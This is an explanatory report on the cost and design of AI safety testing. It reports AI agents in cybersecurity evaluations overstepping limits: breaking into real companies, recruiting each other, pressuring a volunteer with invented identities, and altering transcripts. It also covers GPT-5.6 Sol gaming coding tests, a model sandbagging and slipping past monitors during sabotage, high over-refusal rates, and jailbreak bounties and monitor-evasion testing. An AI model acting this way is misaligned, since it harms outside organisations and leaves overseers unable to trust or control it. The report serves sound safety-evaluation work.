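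Developers therefore need to know how awareness changes behaviour as well as how common it is. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If those transcripts were worthless as evidence of ordinary behaviour, 1,000 transcripts with no failures would count as only 570, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 0.53%. The loss of evidence could be greater, because models may be most suspicious in the tempting scenarios where a failure is most likely.

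Models show less awareness of being tested when scenarios are more realistic. Anthropic added a classifier to its auditing tool, Petri, to make the auditor rewrite anything implausible before the tested model sees it. The researchers also rewrote many instructions by hand. For Claude models, the classifier alone cut awareness by a median of 37.2% and the rewritten instructions alone by 21.7%. Together they cut it by 47.3%. Judges detected awareness from what the models wrote, so the effect on suspicion the models didn't express is unknown.

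Greater realism also made the results harder to interpret. Several models took less drastic action on their own initiative in the new scenarios, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave among the added details. A lower failure rate in a more realistic test may therefore mean only that fewer models detected the opportunity.

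Developers have to budget for rebuilding old scenarios for each new model, because a scenario that convinces one model may look artificial to the next. Otherwise, the same test will tell them less every year. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near American levels within months.

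### Tests that reached the real world

In 2026 several models made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's network to find a hidden piece of data. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but internet access was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment.

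Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude broke into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total. In four of them, Claude attacked the same company, whose name matched the fictional target's, and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. When there were signs that the targets were real, Opus 4.7 continued, while Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to the conclusion that they were simulated. A newer research model stopped, but only after breaking into one system.

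Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If the six had been spread evenly, a sample of 1,000 runs would have had roughly a 4% chance of including at least one. But four came from a single scenario, so a developer that happened to run that scenario often would have seen the problem much sooner.

OpenAI's incident was worse. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some of their safeguards switched off, on a network meant to be isolated. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They took credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. The incident did not result from a false belief that the targets were simulated. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

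Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several signals. OpenAI's monitoring had found the agents' behaviour, but nobody had put the reports together in time. By 26 May an internal team had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July agents caused an outage, and responders found that they had gained administrator-level control of a shared system. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again.

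METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack, and many of them recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test scored them more than to steal the answers. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

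The 3/*n* rule assumes independent runs, but 700 agents that recruit one another are closer to one large failure than to 700 small ones. A developer could test a single agent any number of times and never see this recruitment. Agents had also made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts METR checked, so people searching for dangerous behaviour need records that the agents cannot change.

The inquiry was narrow but expensive. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no fee, and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. The around 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and METR could state where OpenAI had removed something important. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's earlier incidents or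 its plans to prevent new ones. METR told The Decoder that a full investigation, which would also trace the behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem later that month. It had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

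Of the ten runs with incidents, nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The five other models had none in 44 runs combined. Even if those five shared the same failure rate, this result would be consistent with a rate as high as about 7%, so it is weak evidence that they were safer.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
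| Runs or agents involved | About 700 agents in the attack | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| First harmful activity outside | July 2026 | April 2026 | 25 July 2026 |
| Discovery | 19 July | 23–24 July | 28 July |

Meta also disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked another company after a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, the same firm that Anthropic used. An outside tester that works for several developers can repeat the same mistake with each of them. In September Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, KTVU reported.

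### Paying for isolation and supervision

Developers run these tests without the usual safeguards because they want to know what the underlying model can do. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. A test without those safeguards needs other protection, and a team should include the cost of that protection when it decides whether to run the test. At a minimum, the team has to pay engineers to check every route to the internet before the first run, and it needs monitoring that can stop a run in progress and someone on duty with the authority to stop it.

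AISI caught the activity because its general security system detected unusual data leaving the network, and its staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself. It is now adding such monitoring, along with tighter controls on internet access.

Isolating an agent can make a test less informative. Without the internet, the agent lacks tools that a real attacker would have, and an artificial network gives it more reason to suspect that it is being tested. AISI plans to allow only the access it can justify for each test, which takes more staff time than blocking everything or leaving the connection open.

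Checking the tasks themselves takes fewer resources. Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that made the challenge look unsolvable within the rules, similar to the impossible tasks at OpenAI, and two of Anthropic's three incidents began when Claude couldn't reach its intended target. Having an engineer confirm that each task has a legitimate solution removes one reason for an agent to go outside the task. This check is not enough by itself, since some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

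Developers can also search the transcripts they already have. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion. Developers could run a two-day search like this every week without any new tests.

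## Testing safeguards

A safeguard test, unlike a search for dangerous abilities, assumes that the model can do the harmful thing. It measures how much skill, time and money an outsider would need to get the finished product to do it, and checks whether the company would notice the attempt.

Most attacks on safeguards are jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model give help that its developer has trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without a redesign. Someone planning real harm will probably have many questions, and without a universal jailbreak they would have to defeat the safeguards repeatedly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. OpenAI aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort, so a useful test has to measure that effort.

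### From a claim to a retest

The test starts with a claim that its results could disprove. In an invented example, a developer claims that a competent programmer with an ordinary paid account and no experience attacking AI models would need more than 40 hours to make the model write working attack software. The developer hires ten such programmers for 40 hours each and gives them the product as customers get it, with every filter on.

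Three people succeed, after 12, 25 and 31 hours, and seven run out of time. The claim is therefore wrong for three of the ten people. The successes take 23 hours on average, but that figure excludes the hours worked by the seven who failed. Dividing all 348 hours worked by the three successes gives a fairer estimate of one success per 116 hours.

Engineers then try each successful attack on 50 forbidden requests to see how broadly it works. If three attacks work on 4, 12 and 48 of them, the third is by far the most serious. The quality of the answers matters too, because a jailbreak can make the model less capable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some attacks cut a model's score on difficult science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. OpenAI rates jailbreaks first by how much forbidden behaviour they unlock and then by how much ability the model loses.

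After a repair, the engineers can easily rerun the old attacks and variations on them, but this shows only that the known kinds of attack no longer work. To measure again how much effort an attack takes, they need ten new programmers who have not seen the repair. The first ten have had up to 40 hours of practice, and anyone who knows what changed can target it or work around it, an advantage an outsider would not have.

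This retest needs at least about ten people. If the repair did nothing and each newcomer still had a 30% chance of success, all ten would fail only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Five newcomers would all fail 17% of the time, and the developer could easily mistake their failures for evidence that the repair worked.

OpenAI did something similar for its Astra model but did not publish the hours involved. Known jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) on its benchmark. A search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

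The law firm Burges Salmon reports that CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. A one-day repair leaves no time for a full retest before deployment, so the developer has to schedule one afterwards.

### Choosing the attackers

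To test safeguards, developers can use their own staff, outside experts, members of the public or other AI models as attackers. Each option uses a different resource and misses different weaknesses.

| Attackers | Main costs | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Specialists' time, taken from other safety work | Methods that nobody on the team has thought of |
| Outside experts | Fees, and engineers' time to set up access | Attacks that take longer than the contract allows |
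| Public bounties | Prizes, screening applicants and grading entries | Attacks by people who think the reward is too small or want to keep their method secret |
| Automated attackers | Chips, and staff to build and check the system | Unfamiliar strategies, and successes that the automatic grader doesn't recognise |

OpenAI's staff did much of their testing of Astra with access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which real attackers can't see. This access made weaknesses easier to find. Four private firms had less access, but they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI did not report the firms' hours or fees, so it is hard to tell how serious an effort Astra resisted.

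Automated attackers can try far more prompts than people can. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that would cost over $700,000, enough to pay 14 bounties of $50,000. For Astra, OpenAI reported 200,000 hours, but that figure covers only one part of the search and only the computation by the model under attack. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI tested Astra less. OpenAI's newer attackers also find more with the same compute.

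A fixed set of old attacks can make a new model look stronger than it is. OpenAI tested its models, without the product's other safeguards, on prompts that attacker models had designed to defeat earlier models. In the high-risk biology set, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the attacks and Astra resisted 97.3%. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the improvement probably isn't just memorisation. But none of the attacker models had adapted to Astra, as a determined person would.

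Attackers can also keep trying. Astra resisted 91.5% of the cybersecurity attacks in the same test. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, Astra would withstand ten attempts 41% of the time and 50 attempts about 1% of the time. OpenAI therefore runs a second test in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

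### Bounties with and without winners

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for two public tests of filters that block questions about weapons. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody won the reward of up to $15,000, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so Anthropic had to change it before it was practical to deploy.

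In February 2025, Anthropic then put a cheaper version online for a week and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the next two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

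A bounty that nobody wins, like a search that finds no failures, only puts an upper limit on how often attempts succeed. If successes arrive at random, none in 3,000 hours gives a 95% upper bound of about one per 1,000 hours. That result is consistent with a system that 25 equally skilled people could expect to break in a 40-hour week. If only a tenth of the hours came from people with a realistic chance, the bound rises to about one success per 100 hours of their work.

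The reward affects who takes part. A $15,000 prize for 3,000 hours of combined work averages $5 an hour across the group, and only if someone wins. A skilled attacker might prefer paid work or save a method for the next contest. Larger rewards can attract more skilled attackers, but a developer still has to record who took part and how long they worked.

OpenAI has published less about its bounties. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and kept the top reward at $25,000. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants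 must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement did not include the number of participants, hours or winners, so OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had won or because it wanted stronger applicants.

Test results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. A real attacker can use a different method for each question instead of finding one prompt that answers them all. Anthropic's demo had four successes if attackers only had to get all the answers, but one if their method also had to be clearly universal. Developers should publish both counts.

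Grading can also hide successes. Anthropic's automatic grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Most people affected ran it again, and Anthropic calculated that a corrected grader would have changed 0.26% of results. That error rate is small, but one wrongly graded entry can change the outcome of a contest with one or two winners.

### How quickly experts get through

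The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK's AI Security Institute describes universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. For a model released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. The first model complied with 98% of harmful requests under attack, and the second with 89%.

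Those hours apply only to the type of request tested. On one model, the institute's experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests, but only 10 minutes for another type of request. A developer that has tested only its biological safeguards therefore knows little about how well it has protected the model against hackers. Models whose weights anyone can download are also quick to break, since users can remove the safeguards, and one took 20 minutes.

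More capable models were not much harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The AI Security Institute concluded that the effort companies put into building and testing defences mattered most. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the institute's testing involved 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Every model was vulnerable, and the attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or roughly one for every 29 attempts.

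The institute has also bypassed newer safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes what appears to be the same test, in which the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent.

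The AI Security Institute's six hours and the thousands of hours in Anthropic's contests measure different kinds of work. The institute's testers are specialists, and in another test The Star described, they used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts. The six hours presumably exclude the time they spent building such tools in earlier years. Developers may also give them access that the public doesn't have. Burges Salmon notes that for earlier OpenAI models, this included versions trained without refusals. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

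That advantage can disappear once experts publish a method or turn it into software. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that measured its safeguards before then can't assume that the number of hours it recorded is still accurate.

Anthropic reports that 1,700 hours of attacks on its newer filters, with 198,000 attempts, turned up one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. By the same calculation as before, the upper bound is about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours. This is weaker than the prototype's bound because the attackers spent less time. The newer filters may well be better, but we can't tell from the hours alone.

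### Whether anyone would notice

A jailbreak that takes hundreds of attempts gives the company hundreds of chances to catch the attacker. Participants in Anthropic's demo averaged about 885 chats each. If each chat had a 1% chance of triggering a human review of the account, only about one person in 7,300 would get through that many chats without a review. If the chance were 0.1% per chat, about 41% of people would.

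Anthropic left its filters unchanged during the demo so that people could study one fixed system. In normal use, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters and then close the gap they had found. The demo therefore tested the filters but not the company's ability to notice and respond to attacks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now also aims to test the company's monitoring. The demo was also easier than a real attack because the grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone following dangerous instructions in a real laboratory would have to find that out by trying them.

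A developer can measure this by recording how many blocked attempts came before each success and whether the monitoring staff, working normally, had opened an investigation. The test should let some attackers use several accounts, because the calculation above fails if nobody connects the attempts made from different accounts. OpenAI faces this problem with businesses that send it requests from many people through one account. It lets these businesses attach an identifier for each user, so that it can restrict one person without blocking everyone else.

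### Paying for monitoring

Developers pay for a jailbreak test once or a few times per model, but for monitoring as long as the model runs. OpenAI's August 2026 system limits this cost by using expensive automated investigators only on what its cheap detectors flag. The investigators search the whole session, including the tools the model used and any reasoning they can read, for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

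OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could continue for an hour after detection even if OpenAI meets both targets.

The overhead of roughly 20% applies only to the inference compute being monitored. For example, a company might use 1,000 units of compute in a month, with 300 for serving customers, 600 for pretraining and other research, and 100 for inference in training runs and tests where the model uses tools. Monitoring only those last 100 units would take another 20, or 2% of the original 1,000. Also monitoring all customer inference at the same rate would add 60 units and bring the total overhead to 8%.

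Outsiders can't do this calculation for OpenAI itself because the company didn't disclose how much of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said the company would not charge customers for monitoring internal research. OpenAI has since added a similar system to customers' sessions in which Astra uses tools, so the monitored share has probably grown.

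Anthropic cut the cost of its filters by adding a cheap first stage. Its 2025 filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model because they checked everything thoroughly. In the newer version, a probe that reuses the model's internal calculations screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which brings the added cost down to about 1%. OpenAI may not be able to reduce its 20% that far, since judging whether an agent overstepped its instructions during a long session is harder than recognising a question about weapons.

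### Missed attacks and false alarms

The lightweight detector's threshold determines how much work reaches the automated investigators and staff. The table shows a hypothetical system that handles a million sessions a day, ten of which are real attacks. The automated investigators pass on 95% of the real attacks they see and 0.5% of the harmless sessions, and staff spend 30 minutes on each alert.

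| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless sessions the detector flags | 1% | 5% |
| Real attacks the detector flags | 95% | 99% |
| Alerts reaching staff each day | 59 | 259 |
| Staff hours each day | 30 | 130 |
| Real attacks missed each day | 0.97 | 0.60 |

Loosening the threshold catches about 0.4 more attacks a day but takes 100 more staff hours a day. If an hour costs $100, each additional attack caught costs about $26,000. That would be worth paying to stop an attack that could shut down a hospital, but not one that would only produce spam. The company would also need more than a dozen extra specialists working each day, whom it may not be able to find. Improving the automated investigators could be better value. Halving their false alarms under the loose threshold would save over 60 staff hours a day without missing any more attacks.

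OpenAI's earlier monitoring of its internal coding agents gives some idea of how much human review such a system needs. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports about 1,000 conversations with moderate alerts that people had to review. The system had looked at tens of millions of sessions, according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. If each review took 30 minutes, the total would be 500 hours, or about three months of one person's time. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported themselves. That is encouraging, but neither count would include cases that both the employees and the monitor missed.

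False alarms also inconvenience customers. Astra's monitor can pause a session when it detects a possible serious problem. In some products the user can review the session and resume it, but a session stopped through the API can't restart. Even with a sensitive threshold, the monitor can still miss events or intervene only after the damage, because it runs alongside the agent. Making the agent wait for approval before every action would prevent some of that harm but make long tasks much slower.

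Safeguards that refuse requests face the same trade-off. SecureBio, which tests biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests answered fell from 99% to 95.3%. Astra therefore let through about half as many dangerous requests as GPT-5.6 Sol, but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones.

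To find out what a monitor misses, developers can instruct a model to evade it. When OpenAI tested Astra this way, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. The results depend heavily on how the simulated attacker behaves, because a monitor that catches a model attacking at every opportunity might miss one that waits for a single good chance. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute published a case study in which the choice of attack policy undermined claims that a monitor was reliable.

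The staff who answer the alerts also need testing, because an alarm achieves nothing if they let the run continue, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face incident. A developer could slip a few staged breaches into the normal alerts each month and time how long staff take to stop the run.

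## Verifying findings before acting on them

Automated searches cost little to run, but people still have to check what they report. Suppose an automated auditor examines 1,000 situations in which a model might behave dangerously, and the danger is real in 20 of them. If the auditor catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, it returns 18 real findings and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of its findings are real. If a researcher needs four hours to check each finding, checking all 67 takes 268 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

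### How cheap search moves the bottleneck

With more chips, the developer could search 10,000 candidates, ten times as many as before. At the same rates, the auditor would return 670 findings, which would take 2,680 hours to check. Two researchers with four weeks before a release have 320 hours, enough to check 80 findings. If they check them in random order, they will confirm about 21 real problems, compared with 18 from the smaller search, and leave nearly 160 real ones unchecked.

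The queue of findings to verify shrinks little when models improve. If only two of the original 1,000 candidates were real, the auditor would still return about 52 findings, and fewer than 4% of them would be real. Software security already has a similar backlog. ThreatCluster's *Claude Mythos Unleashes Vulnerability Discovery Bottleneck* reports over 26,000 findings from Anthropic's model since April 2026, of which about 10% had reached disclosure.

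A developer in this position gains more from faster checking than from more searching. Suppose the first half hour of each check is enough to rule out 30 of the 49 false findings. The team would spend 33.5 hours on that step and 129.5 hours finishing the other 37 checks, for a total of 163 hours instead of 268. It should therefore start with the quick checks and save the longer ones for the findings that remain.

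### Six checks, from cheap to expensive

The easiest check is to rerun the same model on the same task with the same settings. Failing to reproduce a finding in a few reruns doesn't disprove it, because a small sample can easily miss rare behaviour. OpenAI (2025) used 13 scheming tasks to test whether a model would take a forbidden action and then lie about it, and ran each task 100 times.

A researcher should next read the raw transcripts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides the record into what the agent received, what it did and what it produced. The inputs are a good place to start, because the instructions may have asked for the behaviour. The agent's written reasoning often reveals its intent before it acts. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), automated log analysis revealed that an official agent for one benchmark had examples from the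 benchmark in its instructions. The researchers had to drop the agent from their analysis after they had finished evaluating it.

AI scanners can point a reader to the right passages, but *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists their reliability on long transcripts as an open question. The leaderboard's researchers read a sample of the logs their scanner had flagged. Checking flagged logs can show how often the scanner raises false alarms, but not how often it misses cases.

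If the behaviour still looks real, the researcher varies the prompt and settings to find out what it depends on. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt reported incidents involving AI agents and ran them on five models. In four of these, the agent's instructions included a sentence about scoring or a deadline that was not in the original report. Agents caused harm in 27 of 59 sessions with the sentence and 27 of 57 without it, so the sentence was not the cause. If the harm had disappeared without the sentence, the finding would have applied only to agents under that kind of pressure.

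The next check is for faults in the scorer, the program or model that decides whether a run counts as harmful. In two of the rebuilt incidents, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm. Researchers can catch such faults by scoring some runs by hand, including ones that passed, and by running a control, a version of the task without the danger. In seven incidents that did reproduce, however, no control passed the researchers' checks, in some cases because the control lacked the route by which the harm happened. Part of the measured difference between the task and its control may therefore have come from faults in the control.

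After that, people who took no part in the original work repeat it with their own code, because rerunning the first team's program would also repeat any bugs in it. This can take days, so it makes sense mainly for findings that could change a decision.

The last check is to run the same test on an unrelated model. If that model behaves the same way, the cause may be the task itself or something common to many models. If only the new model behaves this way, its training is a more likely cause.

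Another model can also help explain why a finding failed to reproduce. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* describes running a cheap model on the rebuilt task for two or three sessions and telling it to follow every instruction it encounters. If even this model causes no harm, the task may lack something that the original had. The check flagged 44 of the 51 incidents that the five main models did not reproduce, but only 6 of the 55 for which they gave at least suggestive support. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence against the original report until someone has read the transcripts.

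### When the scoring rule decides the result

Repeating a test can't settle a result that depends on how the researchers define success. METR had this problem in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

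METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
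|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule, so its ranking also depends on which rule is used.

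Each rule has a drawback. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating attempts as failures can understate its ability. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which made the interval extremely wide.

More runs of the same tasks would narrow the intervals but might not bring the three estimates closer together. METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks to do that. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR thinks wording influences how often models cheat.

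METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing models and would not fully automate AI research. A developer with a result like this should report every version of it and check whether its decision depends on which version it uses. If it does, the developer needs different evidence.

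METR also found the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR could become more concerned about a future model with far fewer such problems, since it might have learned to evade monitoring. A sudden improvement therefore needs checking too.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some outside filters relaxed. This gave each company a check by separate people using separate code. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some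 sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users.

OpenAI found that Claude models followed the correct instructions well when a user's request conflicted with the system's rules. On questions of fact, the models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept their error rate low but made them less useful.

OpenAI's jailbreak test shows how much an automatic grader can distort a comparison. The test combined 60 forbidden questions with about 20 variations of each, and the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff reviewed many of the errors by hand and concluded that most of this gap came from the grader. In one case, a landlord asked how to exclude certain tenants without saying so. Claude Sonnet 4 refused bluntly and passed. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful criteria and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone, and the grader marked that as a failure.

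Anthropic's tests had the opposite problem. It ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues published no scores for deception or self-preservation because the auditing agent often failed to set up those scenarios properly and the judge struggled to follow them.

They also ran a second auditing agent, which used a different model and held shorter conversations, 50 times on each model. It mostly found ways to get harmful information, and on this test o3 was no better than the Claude 4 models. o3's apparent advantage in the first test therefore depended partly on the auditor, and anyone who saw only those results would have been too confident in o3.

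The companies had also designed some of their tests around their own models' weaknesses. OpenAI developed almost all of its scheming tasks against its smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems. Such tests can make another company's model look better than it is. The companies exchanged results before publication so that each could correct misunderstandings, but the exercise took a lot of organising. Anthropic expects joint exercises to remain a small part of its testing and thinks that publishing the tests for others to run would scale better.

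### Checking research done by AI agents

AI agents can now propose fixes as well as produce findings, which adds to the work that needs checking. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the results. They continued until progress stopped or 48 hours had passed.

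The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each, the researchers measured

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

so a rise from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven progress. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 2% of the gaps would score 17%, compared with 34% for an ordinary average.

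Before each run, the agent described its method in a short paper that it could not change after seeing the result. Monitors, including one running on Opus 4.8, read the code to check that it matched the paper and used no benchmark data or help from a stronger model. A separate program scored the results and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers used this benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so its scores for the chosen methods were no longer unbiased. They therefore tested those methods with Petri audits, which they had not used in making the selection. The methods did better than the original model on almost every problem and conversation length. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times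 as large.

The agents also did better than people, though the comparison was uneven. The researchers asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on a proposal. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated its score. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

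In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents produced far more methods than people could rerun. At four hours each, checking all 1,601 would take over 6,400 hours. Automated search is easier to scale for fixes than for dangers, because a team looking for a fix needs to verify only the few methods it might use, while a team looking for dangers has to deal with every credible report.

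A later review of the records found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count leaves out any cheating the monitors missed. The study also did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Agents do much worse when no benchmark can measure success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chips to answer each question. The original researchers then graded the results.

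Both rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but drew broad conclusions from small or artificial datasets. In one case, the agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data, failed, and argued that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

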